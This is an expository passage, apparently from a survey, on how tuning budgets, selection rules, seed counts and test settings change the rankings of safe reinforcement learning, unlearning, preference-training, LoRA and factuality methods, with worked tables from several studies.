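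In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that replaces dangerous actions with safer ones. They ran PPO-Lagrangian with what they call standard hyperparameters, changing only the network width and the amount of experience per update between their two tasks. For their own method, they changed at least ten hyperparameters between the tasks. Their list of PPO-Lagrangian's hyperparameters doesn't include the clip value.

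They report at least 100 times fewer failures during training than with PPO-Lagrangian. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because PPO-Lagrangian must incur failures before its multiplier rises, whatever its other settings. Their claim to match or exceed PPO-Lagrangian's reward is more fragile, because a single default setting cut that reward by more than two thirds on Point Push.

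Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, took more care with their baseline. Their agent crosses a simulated city by choosing *options*, multi-step moves such as driving to the next intersection on the left. Their method estimates the chance that each option will finish safely and makes the agent less likely to choose risky ones. The main constrained baseline combines the same options with PPO and a multiplier. For each of two maps, Ascari and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four cost bounds and four multiplier learning rates, with three seeds each.

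On the larger map, the choice decided whether the baseline could do the task at all. These are the results with a cost bound of 0:

| Multiplier learning rate | Average return | Safety violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

A return of about 0.6 means that the agent reliably reached its goal. The values 0.405 and 0.203 are almost exactly two thirds and one third of 0.607, which suggests that two of the three runs succeeded in the first case and one in the second. If the team had adopted 0.15 without searching, they would have reported that the baseline never reaches the goal. On the smaller map, returns stayed between 0.703 and 0.745 for all 16 configurations, so a search there would not have revealed the problem.

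The search makes their main result much more convincing. As the baseline, they used the configuration with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. On the larger map, their method, which learned about safety as it went, had 83% fewer violations than this baseline. Every baseline configuration that reliably reached the goal had at least 773 violations in the search, so a better choice among the 16 configurations would not have eliminated the difference.

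Ascari and colleagues did not report a search over the basic PPO values. All their methods used a clip value of 0.15, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Tomilin and colleagues found that such values usually affected reward much more than the multiplier's settings did. The results on the larger map show that the multiplier's learning rate can matter just as much, so a search limited to either group of settings could miss a large shortfall.

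## Choosing the best configuration when safety and performance conflict

When a benchmark has a single score, the best configuration is the one that scores highest. Safety methods have at least two scores, one for doing the task and one for avoiding harm, and a configuration that does well on one often does badly on the other. For example, a robot that never moves breaks no vases, but it also fails to do its task. Calling a baseline "tuned" therefore means little without a *selection rule*, the criterion researchers use to pick one configuration from those they tried.

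### Four rules and two winners

Suppose researchers try two configurations of method A and two of method B on the vase-avoiding robot, and test each configuration over 100 trips. The combined score is the harmonic mean of R and S, 2RS/(R + S), where R is the number of trips that reach the charger and S is 100 minus the number of broken vases. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two numbers, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

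| Configuration | Trips that reach the charger | Vases broken | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 95 | 40 | 73.5 |
| A2 | 75 | 9 | 82.2 |
| B1 | 85 | 12 | 86.5 |
| B2 | 70 | 3 | 81.3 |

Here are four common rules applied to these numbers. "Solving the task" means reaching the charger on at least 70 trips, and the cost bound is 10 vases.

| Selection rule | Choice for A | Choice for B | Winner |
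|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | A1 (95 trips) | B1 (85 trips) | A |
| Fewest violations among configurations that solve the task | A2 (9 vases) | B2 (3 vases) | B |
| Highest reward within the cost bound | A2 (75 trips) | B2 (70 trips) | A |
| Highest combined score | A2 (82.2) | B1 (86.5) | B |

Two of the rules also depend on a threshold that someone has to choose. If solving the task required 72 trips, B2 would drop out and A would win with 9 broken vases to B1's 12. If the limit on broken vases were 12, B1 would qualify and B would win with 85 trips to A's 75. The combined score has no threshold, but it implicitly sets how many extra trips make up for each broken vase. It ranks B1 above B2 because B1 completes 15 more trips, even though B1 breaks four times as many vases, and an owner of irreplaceable vases would reverse that ranking.

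Some papers set the threshold relative to a rival method. *CALIBURN* (2026), which proposes a way to remove hazardous knowledge from language models, counts forgetting as satisfactory if it exceeds 80% of RMU's, and usefulness as satisfactory if it drops by no more than 15%. Under this rule, a poorly tuned RMU would lower the forgetting threshold for every other method.

### Different rules for different methods

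A fair comparison requires the same selection rule as well as equal tuning budgets. For example, a paper could compare method A with an identical copy of itself and test the same two configurations of each. The researchers choose the "new" copy's configuration by fewest violations among those that solve the task, and the "baseline" copy's by highest reward. They could then report that the new method breaks 9 vases instead of 40, a reduction of 78%. A careful reader would see that successful trips also fell, from 95 to 75, but couldn't tell from the results that the two methods are the same.

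Ascari and colleagues used different rules to choose configurations for two of their baselines. For the constrained baseline, they chose the configuration with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. For the other, which subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation, they tried six penalties and kept the one with the fewest violations, whether or not the agent reached its goal. The difference was harmless here because the agent never reached the goal on the larger map with any of the six penalties, and it learned the task on the smaller map with all of them.

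The same difference would have mattered a great deal for the constrained baseline on the larger map. These are the configurations that three rules would have picked from its 16:

| Selection rule | Average return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest return | 0.610 | 835 |
| Fewest violations among configurations that solve the task (used) | 0.602 | 773 |
| Fewest violations, with no other condition | 0.000 | 206 |

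Ascari and colleagues' method had 83% fewer violations than this baseline, or roughly 130 if the baseline's count stayed near 773 in the final runs. If they had used the baseline configuration with 206 violations instead, the reduction would have been a little over a third, and the baseline would have looked unable to do the task.

### Selecting under a cost limit

Under a strict cost bound, a tiny difference in cost can determine which configuration is chosen. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 74.7 with a cost of 25.1 when the clip value was 0.2, and a reward of 25.3 with a cost of 24.6 when it was 0.3. If Tomilin and colleagues had tried only these two values and applied their bound of 25 strictly, they would have picked 0.3, giving up two thirds of the reward for a 2% reduction in cost.

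Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, suggests a softer rule for choosing among trained models:

selection score = R − η₁ × max(0, C − d) − η₂ × violation rate − η₃ × response time

R and C are the average reward and cost in validation runs, d is the cost bound, and the violation rate is the share of steps with any cost. The researcher chooses the three weights, η₁ to η₃. Bista's example code sets η₁ to 10. With that value and without the last two terms, the configuration that earned 74.7 would lose one point for exceeding the bound by 0.1 and would still have the highest score by a wide margin.

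But the weights have to suit the task. On Hopper, where PPO earns about 2,790, a penalty of 10 points per unit of excess cost would hardly matter. Choosing weights also brings back the problem that a cost bound was meant to avoid. Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that designers who subtract a penalty from the reward can't work out beforehand which weight will give the level of safety they want.

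Bista considers the exact formula less important than the principle that researchers should tune for the claim they want to make. A paper that claims better safety should include safety in the rule it uses to select configurations for both the baselines and the new method, and should state that rule.

### Forgetting too much in OpenUnlearning

The choice of metrics can change a ranking even when every method has the same selection rule. Dorna and colleagues gave each unlearning method three scores from 0 to 1. The memorization score is higher when the model has forgotten more. The utility score measures general usefulness and fluency. The privacy score comes from attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. It is high when these attacks give about the same results as they do on a model retrained without the forget set. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

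| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three (rank of 8) | Without privacy (rank of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The retrained model is the ideal that unlearning tries to imitate, and its memorization score is only 0.31. It has never seen the forget set, but it still finds some of the correct answers fairly plausible. GradDiff's 0.97 means that it avoids those answers far more strongly than a model that never learned them. Without the privacy score, nothing counts against this, and the ideal model itself would rank below six of the eight methods. (The published table lists 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but its memorization and utility scores give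 0.47.)

Whether excessive forgetting matters depends on the purpose. It may not matter to a developer removing instructions for a weapon, but it should concern a company deleting a customer's records, because the unnatural gap can reveal that the customer's data was once there.

Dorna and colleagues selected configurations by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, leaving privacy out of the tuning. Their privacy scores require a retrained model, and a developer who had one would not need unlearning. Tuning on those scores would therefore use information that developers don't have in practice.

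The researchers tuned on the forget set, which suits the claim they wanted to test. Tuning on test data is usually a mistake because test data stand for future cases that the developer can't see. In this kind of unlearning, however, the developer knows exactly which examples the model must forget, and can keep checking and adjusting until it has forgotten them. Chew and colleagues wanted to know whether forgetting carries over to questions the method has not seen, so they were stricter and selected configurations by scores on the training examples only.

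Tuning by one score and ranking by another still has a drawback. The selection rule favoured configurations that forget as much as possible, and GradDiff then lost points in the final score for doing so. One of the 19 rejected GradDiff configurations might have forgotten less and scored better on privacy. GradDiff's last place therefore reflects the selection rule as well as the method. Dorna and colleagues warn that model selection can significantly affect rankings, and they leave open whether tuning and final ranking should use different metrics.

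### Comparing at matched safety

Another approach is to hold one score equal and compare the other. If two robots each break 9 vases per 100 trips, the one that completes more trips is better. This comparison doesn't require deciding how to weigh broken vases against completed trips.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to compare unlearning methods at equal levels of retained knowledge that takes little compute. The paper measures knowledge by how little of an answer's beginning a model needs to complete the rest word for word. On this measure, gradient ascent removed more of the unwanted knowledge and NPO kept more of the rest, so neither was clearly better. The researchers then mixed each unlearned model with the original. A mix might take 70% of each parameter's value from the unlearned model and 30%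 from the original, which restores some of the lost knowledge, both wanted and unwanted. They adjusted the proportions until both methods kept about the same amount of wanted knowledge, and found that NPO then removed more of the unwanted knowledge.

Mixing needs no further training, but neither method produced the mixed model. A method might do better with gentler training than with stronger training followed by mixing. Dorna and colleagues also object that the measure doesn't detect excessive forgetting or damage to the model's fluency, so two models can score the same even if one has forgotten too much or become less fluent.

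The ranking may also depend on the performance level at which researchers match the methods. *GRU* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge, used the same mixing technique to match methods at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance. The method's advantage held at all three levels, which is better evidence than a win at one level chosen by its inventors.

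Choosing the tolerance in advance helps too. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) tested whether specially altered training data preserve an image classifier's accuracy better than ordinary retain-set training. The two versions could differ in forgetting by at most 0.25 percentage points, a limit set beforehand, and the actual difference was 0.02. With forgetting matched, the altered data clearly improved accuracy in only one of three seeds.

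In constrained reinforcement learning, methods sometimes reach similar costs with little adjustment. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS both ended close to the cost bound of 25 on Point Push, so comparing their rewards was reasonable. PPOSauté was harder to match. Tomilin and colleagues tried three budget discounts for it, and none brought its cost near the bound on that task.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

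A matched comparison covers one level of safety. To cover them all, researchers can plot every configuration by its safety and performance scores, then discard any configuration if another scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. The remaining configurations form the *Pareto front*, which contains the best available trade-offs. If one method's front lies above the other's everywhere, that method is better however a user weighs safety against performance.

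Often the fronts cross. In the invented example, all four configurations are on the front, and the better method changes three times as the owner accepts more broken vases:

| Vases the owner will accept | Best configuration | Trips that reach the charger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 | B2 | 70 |
| 9 to 11 | A2 | 75 |
| 12 to 39 | B1 | 85 |
| 40 or more | A1 | 95 |

There is no overall winner here, and any paper that names one relies on an unstated choice of how much performance loss is tolerable. Summarizing each front as a single number, such as the area under it, doesn't solve this, because the area includes levels of performance loss that no user would accept.

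Curves also require many training runs. Ten configurations with five seeds each take 50 runs per method, and repeating the search at five cost bounds takes 250. Tomilin and colleagues tested three bounds, 15, 25 and 35, but only for PPO-Lagrangian. Tightening the bound from 25 to 15 reduced the agent's reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Rankings at a bound of 25 may therefore be a poor guide to rankings at 15, where every method has to give up more reward.

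Chance can also distort a front, because a configuration whose seeds happened to give good results is more likely to end up on it. Researchers therefore need to rerun the configurations on the front with new seeds.

A point on the front may not describe a real agent. With a cost bound of 0.3 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.05, Ascari and colleagues' constrained baseline had an average return of 0.402 and 481 violations. Like the similar averages described earlier, this one probably combines two runs that succeeded with one that never did. If so, none of the three agents made the trade of reward for safety that the average suggests when plotted.

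### Averages and worst runs

Researchers usually select a configuration by its average over seeds, but this average can hide rare failures, which may matter most for safety. Suppose ten training runs with configuration X each produce a robot that breaks 5 vases per 100 trips. With configuration Y, nine robots break none and the tenth breaks 40. Y has the better average, 4 against 5, but its worst robot breaks eight times as many vases as any robot trained with X.

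Trimming makes this worse. Bista recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, as a robust way to compare methods across many tasks. This measure would give Y a perfect score of 0 vases. Removing the worst quarter of runs, as Leike and colleagues did in AI Safety Gridworlds, has the same effect. Trimming is reasonable when outliers reveal little about a method, but in safety research an outlier may be the kind of failure the test is meant to detect.

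For safety, Bista also recommends reporting the violation rate, the largest violation and the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. That average needs plenty of data. Tomilin and colleagues tested each final policy on 128 episodes, so the worst 5% would be about six.

Finding rare training failures takes more seeds than estimating an average. If a fraction p of training runs fails, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below shows which failure rates can be ruled out, at 95% confidence, when no run fails.

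| Seeds | Chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 run in 10 | Highest failure rate still plausible if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 14% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 5% |

Tomilin and colleagues found that adding seeds beyond five narrowed the confidence interval around the average only slowly, and they used ten in their main comparison. That is sensible for estimating averages, but five seeds would more often than not miss a failure that occurs in one run in ten. Such failures occur in their benchmark. On the hardest tasks, some agents never learned a useful policy, so the intervals stayed at about 30% of the average even with 20 seeds.

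Comparing worst runs also requires the same number of seeds for each method. The worst of 20 runs will usually be worse than the worst of 3, even if the methods are identical, just as the best of 50 configurations usually beats the best of 1.

### Violations during training

Final scores also leave out any harm the agent does while it is learning. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. They wanted the last figure to include everything the agent did during training, not just its behaviour in separate tests.

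Tomilin and colleagues used a related measure, the average amount by which an agent's cost exceeds the bound during training, divided by the bound. Safe periods don't cancel out dangerous ones in this measure, as they can in a plain average. They computed it for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O, which had won the most combinations of task and level in the main comparison, learned fastest on average but had the most excess cost on nearly every task where agents went over the bound. On a task where a humanoid robot must run without speeding, P3O's cost averaged more than twice the bound during training, yet its final policy was safe.

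If the robot learns in a simulator, those violations harm nobody, and P3O's speed is an advantage. A developer whose robot has to learn among real people would have good reason to choose a slower method. On the running task, FOCOPS was the only one of the four that never exceeded the bound during training, but it barely learned to run.

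## Language model alignment: retuned baselines and failed replications

Developers usually finish a language model by training it on people's preferences, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. Researchers have published many methods for this step since 2023, often claiming to beat earlier ones. Defaults affect those claims through both the training hyperparameters and testing choices, such as how to word the prompt.

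### Preference training and DPO

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. Before using them, developers normally run *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good answers. In the older approach, a separate reward model then learns to give preferred responses higher scores, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

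average of R(y) − β × (KL divergence from the SFT model)

R(y) is the reward model's score for response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Without this penalty, the language model could learn responses that score well only because they exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. For a model that maximizes the objective above, R(y) equals β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π(y) is the probability the model gives to y and π₀(y) is the SFT model's probability. The extra term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared, so the language model can serve as its own reward model. DPO minimizes

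−log σ(β × m), with m = log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))

Here w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The quantity m measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response.

β also determines how far m rises before the push to raise it weakens. That push is β × σ(−βm), which falls to half its starting strength when m reaches about 1.1/β, or 11 if β is 0.1 and 110 if β is 0.01. A lower β therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point.

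### Eight methods after tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with seven alternatives on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they started every method from the same SFT model and planned to try at least six values of β, each with four learning rates. On an easy task, summarizing Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries. With only 500 test posts, chance could produce differences that small.

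Following general instructions was harder. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of prompts with responses judged by another language model. The number of configurations for each method is the number of β values listed multiplied by the number of learning rates.

| Method | Configurations tried | Best β | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 7 | 1.0 | 21.5% |
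| ORPO | 24 | 0.5 | 20.9% |
| IPO | 18 | 0.001 | 19.1% |
| DPO | 18 | 0.003 | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 0.003 | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 0.0003 | 15.2% |
| NCA | 36 | 0.0003 | 15.1% |
| ASFT | 24 | 0.1 | 13.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the alternatives do about as well as DPO or worse. Three of them score higher than DPO in the table, but their confidence intervals, about 2 points either way, overlap with DPO's. SimPO also had the highest ArenaHard score on Mistral 7B, where the team searched over an additional hyperparameter for it.

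The difference between the top four methods and the bottom four is more reliable. The top four are *pairwise*, meaning their losses depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The others are *pointwise*, meaning they raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's separately, even when the gap is already wide. If the kind of loss made no difference, the four pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed, so the advantage may depend on model size and task difficulty.

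The uneven search probably doesn't explain the pattern, since the pointwise methods had more trials on average. Three of them did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so they might have improved at lower rates. But on Mistral 7B all four pairwise methods also did best at the lowest rate, and they still beat the pointwise ones. The team tested SimPO at only one learning rate on the larger Llama model because they were using the same data and model size as SimPO's inventors.

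No single β would have suited all these methods. The best values in the table differ by a factor of more than 3,000, partly because some methods average the log probability over a response's tokens while others sum it. Even for DPO alone, the best β was 0.05 for summaries on the smaller Llama model and 0.003 for general instructions on the larger one.

### A missing hyperparameter

ORPO and ASFT both use the score log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the length-adjusted probability of a response. ORPO compares the scores of the two responses directly, while ASFT treats each one separately. Neither loss originally included β, which multiplies the score. Omitting β is the same as fixing it at 1, but nobody had to choose that value or had reason to think of tuning it, because β did not appear in the loss.

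Gorbatovski and colleagues added β to both losses and searched over it, keeping the learning rate that had worked best with β at 1.

| Task | ORPO's gain from tuning β | ASFT's gain from tuning β |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion parameters | 7.0 points | 43.4 points |
| General instructions, 8 billion parameters | 3.5 points | 8.3 points |

On the summaries, ASFT reached a win rate of 87.2% after tuning, which implies about 44% with β at 1. The SFT model reached 35.6% without preference training. Someone testing ASFT in its published form on this task would have concluded that it barely works. The best β was 0.001, one-fiftieth of the lowest value in the team's standard search for ASFT. The team found it only because they had extended the range for a different analysis.

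Readers can't find a default like this in papers' hyperparameter tables, because the tables have no row for β. Some software uses "beta" for a different hyperparameter, the weight on the preference loss, so a user could tune "beta" for ORPO and leave the β discussed here at 1.

Another hidden choice in the training pipeline was whether to run SFT as a separate stage. ORPO is designed to combine SFT and preference training in one stage. On the larger Llama model, this one-stage version won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test that adjusts for response length. With a separate SFT stage first and the SFT term removed from its loss, ORPO won 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. More tuning doesn't explain the improvement, since the search for settings was larger for the one-stage version.

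ORPO's way of scoring responses works about as well as DPO's when the rest of the training is the same, so a paper would be wrong to use the one-stage result as evidence against the scoring. That result, 14.8%, is still the relevant figure for a developer who wants to avoid a separate SFT stage, and who could reasonably object that ORPO with a β and the extra stage is no longer ORPO.

### The best score and the typical score

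Two methods with the same best score can differ greatly in how easy that score is to reach. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO", asked which method a user with little compute should pick. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model on preference data about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from another dataset, and scored the responses with a reward model.

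DPO and SimPO performed similarly when each used its best configuration. SimPO's average score was 2.7% higher, and it won 51.1% of direct comparisons, while DPO won 47.5%. When the team compared the configurations at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO's share of wins fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs had failed to improve on the SFT model. LN-DPO, which the team adapted from DPO to account for response length, also did better than DPO across the configurations tested.

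This is a good reason to choose SimPO for someone who can run only a few trials, and the evidence comes from a team that invented neither SimPO nor DPO. A laboratory that can run the whole search gains much less from choosing SimPO.

But how robust a method looks depends on the range of values tested. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged from 1.0 to 2.5 and its other hyperparameter covered a similarly narrow range. A wide range contains more poor configurations, which lowers the typical score. DPO's range may also have been too high, since its best β was 0.01 or lower in three of the four Llama and Mistral comparisons by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each range until results levelled off or became very erratic, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SimPO also had 24 combinations of its own hyperparameters, compared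 with five for DPO, so even its small lead at the best configuration may be partly due to the larger search.

### Retuned low-rank adapters

Many researchers lack the computing power to update all of a language model's parameters, so they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the *rank* is 32, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Dozens of papers have proposed improvements to LoRA, usually with plain LoRA as the baseline.

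In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 such papers and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one of the 64 tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. The team then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants. On a small Qwen model learning mathematics, the ten methods' best results were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. On larger models, the gaps reached about 2 points, and no variant was consistently ahead.

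The variants did need different learning rates. PiSSA builds its starting values for B and A from the strongest components of W, whereas plain LoRA starts with B at zero. These are their accuracies on mathematics problems with a one-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | PiSSA ahead by 4.6 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | PiSSA ahead by 3.1 |
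| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% | PiSSA ahead by 0.9 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | LoRA ahead by 1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | LoRA ahead by 4.3 |

At their best learning rates, PiSSA and LoRA are 0.2 points apart. A comparison at a learning rate of 0.00002 would have shown a 50% relative improvement for PiSSA, and one at 0.0011 would have shown PiSSA performing worse than LoRA.

Lee and colleagues traced the difference to the curvature of the loss. If the loss near its minimum is ½kx², where x is the distance from the minimum and k is the curvature, each training step with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηk). When ηk is above 2, x grows with every step and training diverges, so a more sharply curved loss needs a lower learning rate. At the start of training, PiSSA's curvature was about ten times that of plain LoRA, and on the Qwen model its best learning rate was about ten times lower.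 The theory is only approximate. On a larger Llama model, PiSSA also did best at lower rates, but it still worked at a high rate where the other methods collapsed on at least one task.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants. Well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of them, and the learning rate mattered more than any other hyperparameter. Some variants may still be real improvements. Lee and colleagues mention one outside their comparison, LoRA-One, whose inventors searched over learning rates and still found a gain of about 2%. A variant may also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure, such as preserving more of what the model already knew.

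### Five factuality methods on one benchmark

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent reproduction study of five methods for training language models to make fewer false statements. They rebuilt each method in its original setting as far as they could, then applied all five to the same model and compared them on a common benchmark. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

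| Method | Published result | Reproduced result | Main departure from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score 47.9, helpfulness win rate 51.2% | 54.2 and 37.7% | Substitute reward models, newer judge |
| FactAlign | Factuality score up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points | No general-purpose training data |
| KnowRL | No collapse into refusing | 0.2% refusals, but lower final reward | Shorter check of 150 steps |
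| FactGRPO | Biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1% | From 35.8% to 36.9% | 400 of about 3,706 steps, small adapters |
| FAITH | Precision up 1.2 points without its retrieval stage | Up 0.3 points | Shortened reinforcement learning |

The default settings in KnowRL's released code can ruin it as a baseline. The method gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for an honest refusal. If the model answers correctly with probability p, attempting a question earns 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. The paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001, but the released code sets it to 0.0001 and also halves the rank of the adapters. With the paper's values and its preliminary SFT stage, the model refused 0.2% of questions by the end of training. With the released values, it refused more than 98%, even after the same SFT stage. A KnowRL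 baseline trained with the public code's default settings would therefore probably refuse almost every question.

For the common benchmark, the team trained each method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on short factual questions, biographies and other long answers. The only two significant improvements over the untrained model were on biographies. FAITH made a higher share of accurate and relevant claims, but only because its typical biography was about three words long. FactGRPO's combined score for precision and completeness rose from 0.325 to 0.342 once the team left out irrelevant claims. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, FactGRPO lost 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost 25.

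Tuning is also a problem in this comparison, but here it works against the new methods. The untrained model has no training hyperparameters, so poor tuning can't hurt its results, but it may greatly hurt those of each of the five methods. Amatya and colleagues used the hyperparameters from each paper, which had mostly been chosen for other models. They trained rank-32 adapters for the alignment stages and ran each method once.

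Of the five methods, FactGRPO is the most likely to have been held back by its settings. Its inventors updated the whole model with a learning rate of 0.000001, and the reproduction used the same rate to train small adapters. In the Gemma experiments by Lee and colleagues, plain LoRA did best at rates hundreds of times higher, and at 0.000011 it reached only a third of its best accuracy. Those experiments used supervised training, and reinforcement learning may need lower rates, so the comparison is only suggestive. But FactGRPO's reward hardly changed during the 400 steps, as would be expected if the learning rate was too low. Amatya and colleagues themselves say that this run shows what the method achieves with a tenth of the training, not the best it can do.

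The same doubt applies to their finding that adding the alignment stage after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points for any method. They suggest that SFT had already fixed the format and length of the answers, leaving little to improve. Too little training or a poor learning rate would produce the same result, and they can't tell which explanation is right without a search on the new model.

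Some of the criticisms don't depend on tuning. FactGRPO's reward gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question, and about a third of its biographies contained such claims. The team also tested the trained model that KnowRL's inventors released. Its accuracy on 500 short questions, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as published. But refusals rose from 10% to 93% of the questions, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

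The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the published gains, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work. Testing whether they can work would require at least a search over learning rates for each method on the new model.

### Baselines weakened by the test itself

The test setup can also lower an untrained model's score. Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 mathematics problems but puts only 45 of those answers where the scoring program can find them, so it scores 45. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to put nearly every answer in the right place, and its score rises to 59 even though it solves no additional problems. A better prompt or a more flexible scoring program would have produced most of that gain.

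In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning by comparing the scores the papers gave for untrained models with those from the models' developers and from standardized tests. Stoltz and colleagues describe this check as an attempted replication, but the three researchers didn't retrain the models. Most of the papers' scores for untrained models were too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one had done in a better test. Likely causes include a poor sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, as well as prompt wording, length limits and misread answers.

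One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention by reporting that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. The paper used a baseline score of about 49%, but a standardized test put the model at 64.3% before the reward training. From that higher baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 points for random rewards and about 14 for correct ones.

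Those smaller gains are rough estimates because they mix two ways of testing. The trained models might also have scored higher in the standardized test, so the original gains could be partly real. Checking this would require running the same test on the models before and after training, but Chandak and colleagues could not find released copies of the trained models. Their evidence shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not that they were zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link the conflicting conclusions in this field to how well the model and the task match.

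The standardized scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested trained and untrained models in the same way. Reinforcement learning brought little or no significant improvement to small models that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, but it helped more with models that had no such training. Oat-Zero, trained from the same Qwen model as in *Spurious Rewards*, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, about 15 points above its starting point, so some of the progress remains when the baseline is tested properly.

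Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much test settings affect accuracy. Across nine models, changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15%. Changing top_p, which excludes the least likely words from the model's choices, moved it by up to 8%. These settings varied widely between papers. Most used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed responses of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Oat-Zero paper used a temperature of 0 and allowed 3,000. One widely used test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The team recommends using the best temperature and top_p for each model, since a shared value can favour one model over another, just as a shared learning rate can.

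The factuality comparison depends on similar choices. Every model received only the question and produced its most probable next word at each step. FactGRPO had learned to reason in a special format before answering, but it used that format in fewer than 1% of its TruthfulQA responses, and nobody has tested whether a different prompt would recover some of the 18 points it lost. Scoring conventions had even larger effects. Amatya and colleagues gave a precision of zero to any response with no checkable claims, which put FAITH at 0.101 on general instructions. Excluding those responses would have raised its score to 0.781, above the untrained model's 0.618.

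## Measuring how far a ranking depends on tuning

A single reversal, such as PPO-Lagrangian overtaking FOCOPS, shows that tuning can change a ranking, but not how often this happens or how much tuning the methods need before their ranking stabilizes. Researchers have developed several measures for these questions, and in September 2026 a very large study applied some of them to methods that learn from stored data.

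### The best score at each budget

A *tuning curve* plots the expected or median best result of n trials against the budget, n. If the curves of two methods cross, as those of logistic regression and the neural network did, readers can compare the methods at the number of trials they can run. If both curves have flattened, more tuning is unlikely to change the order.

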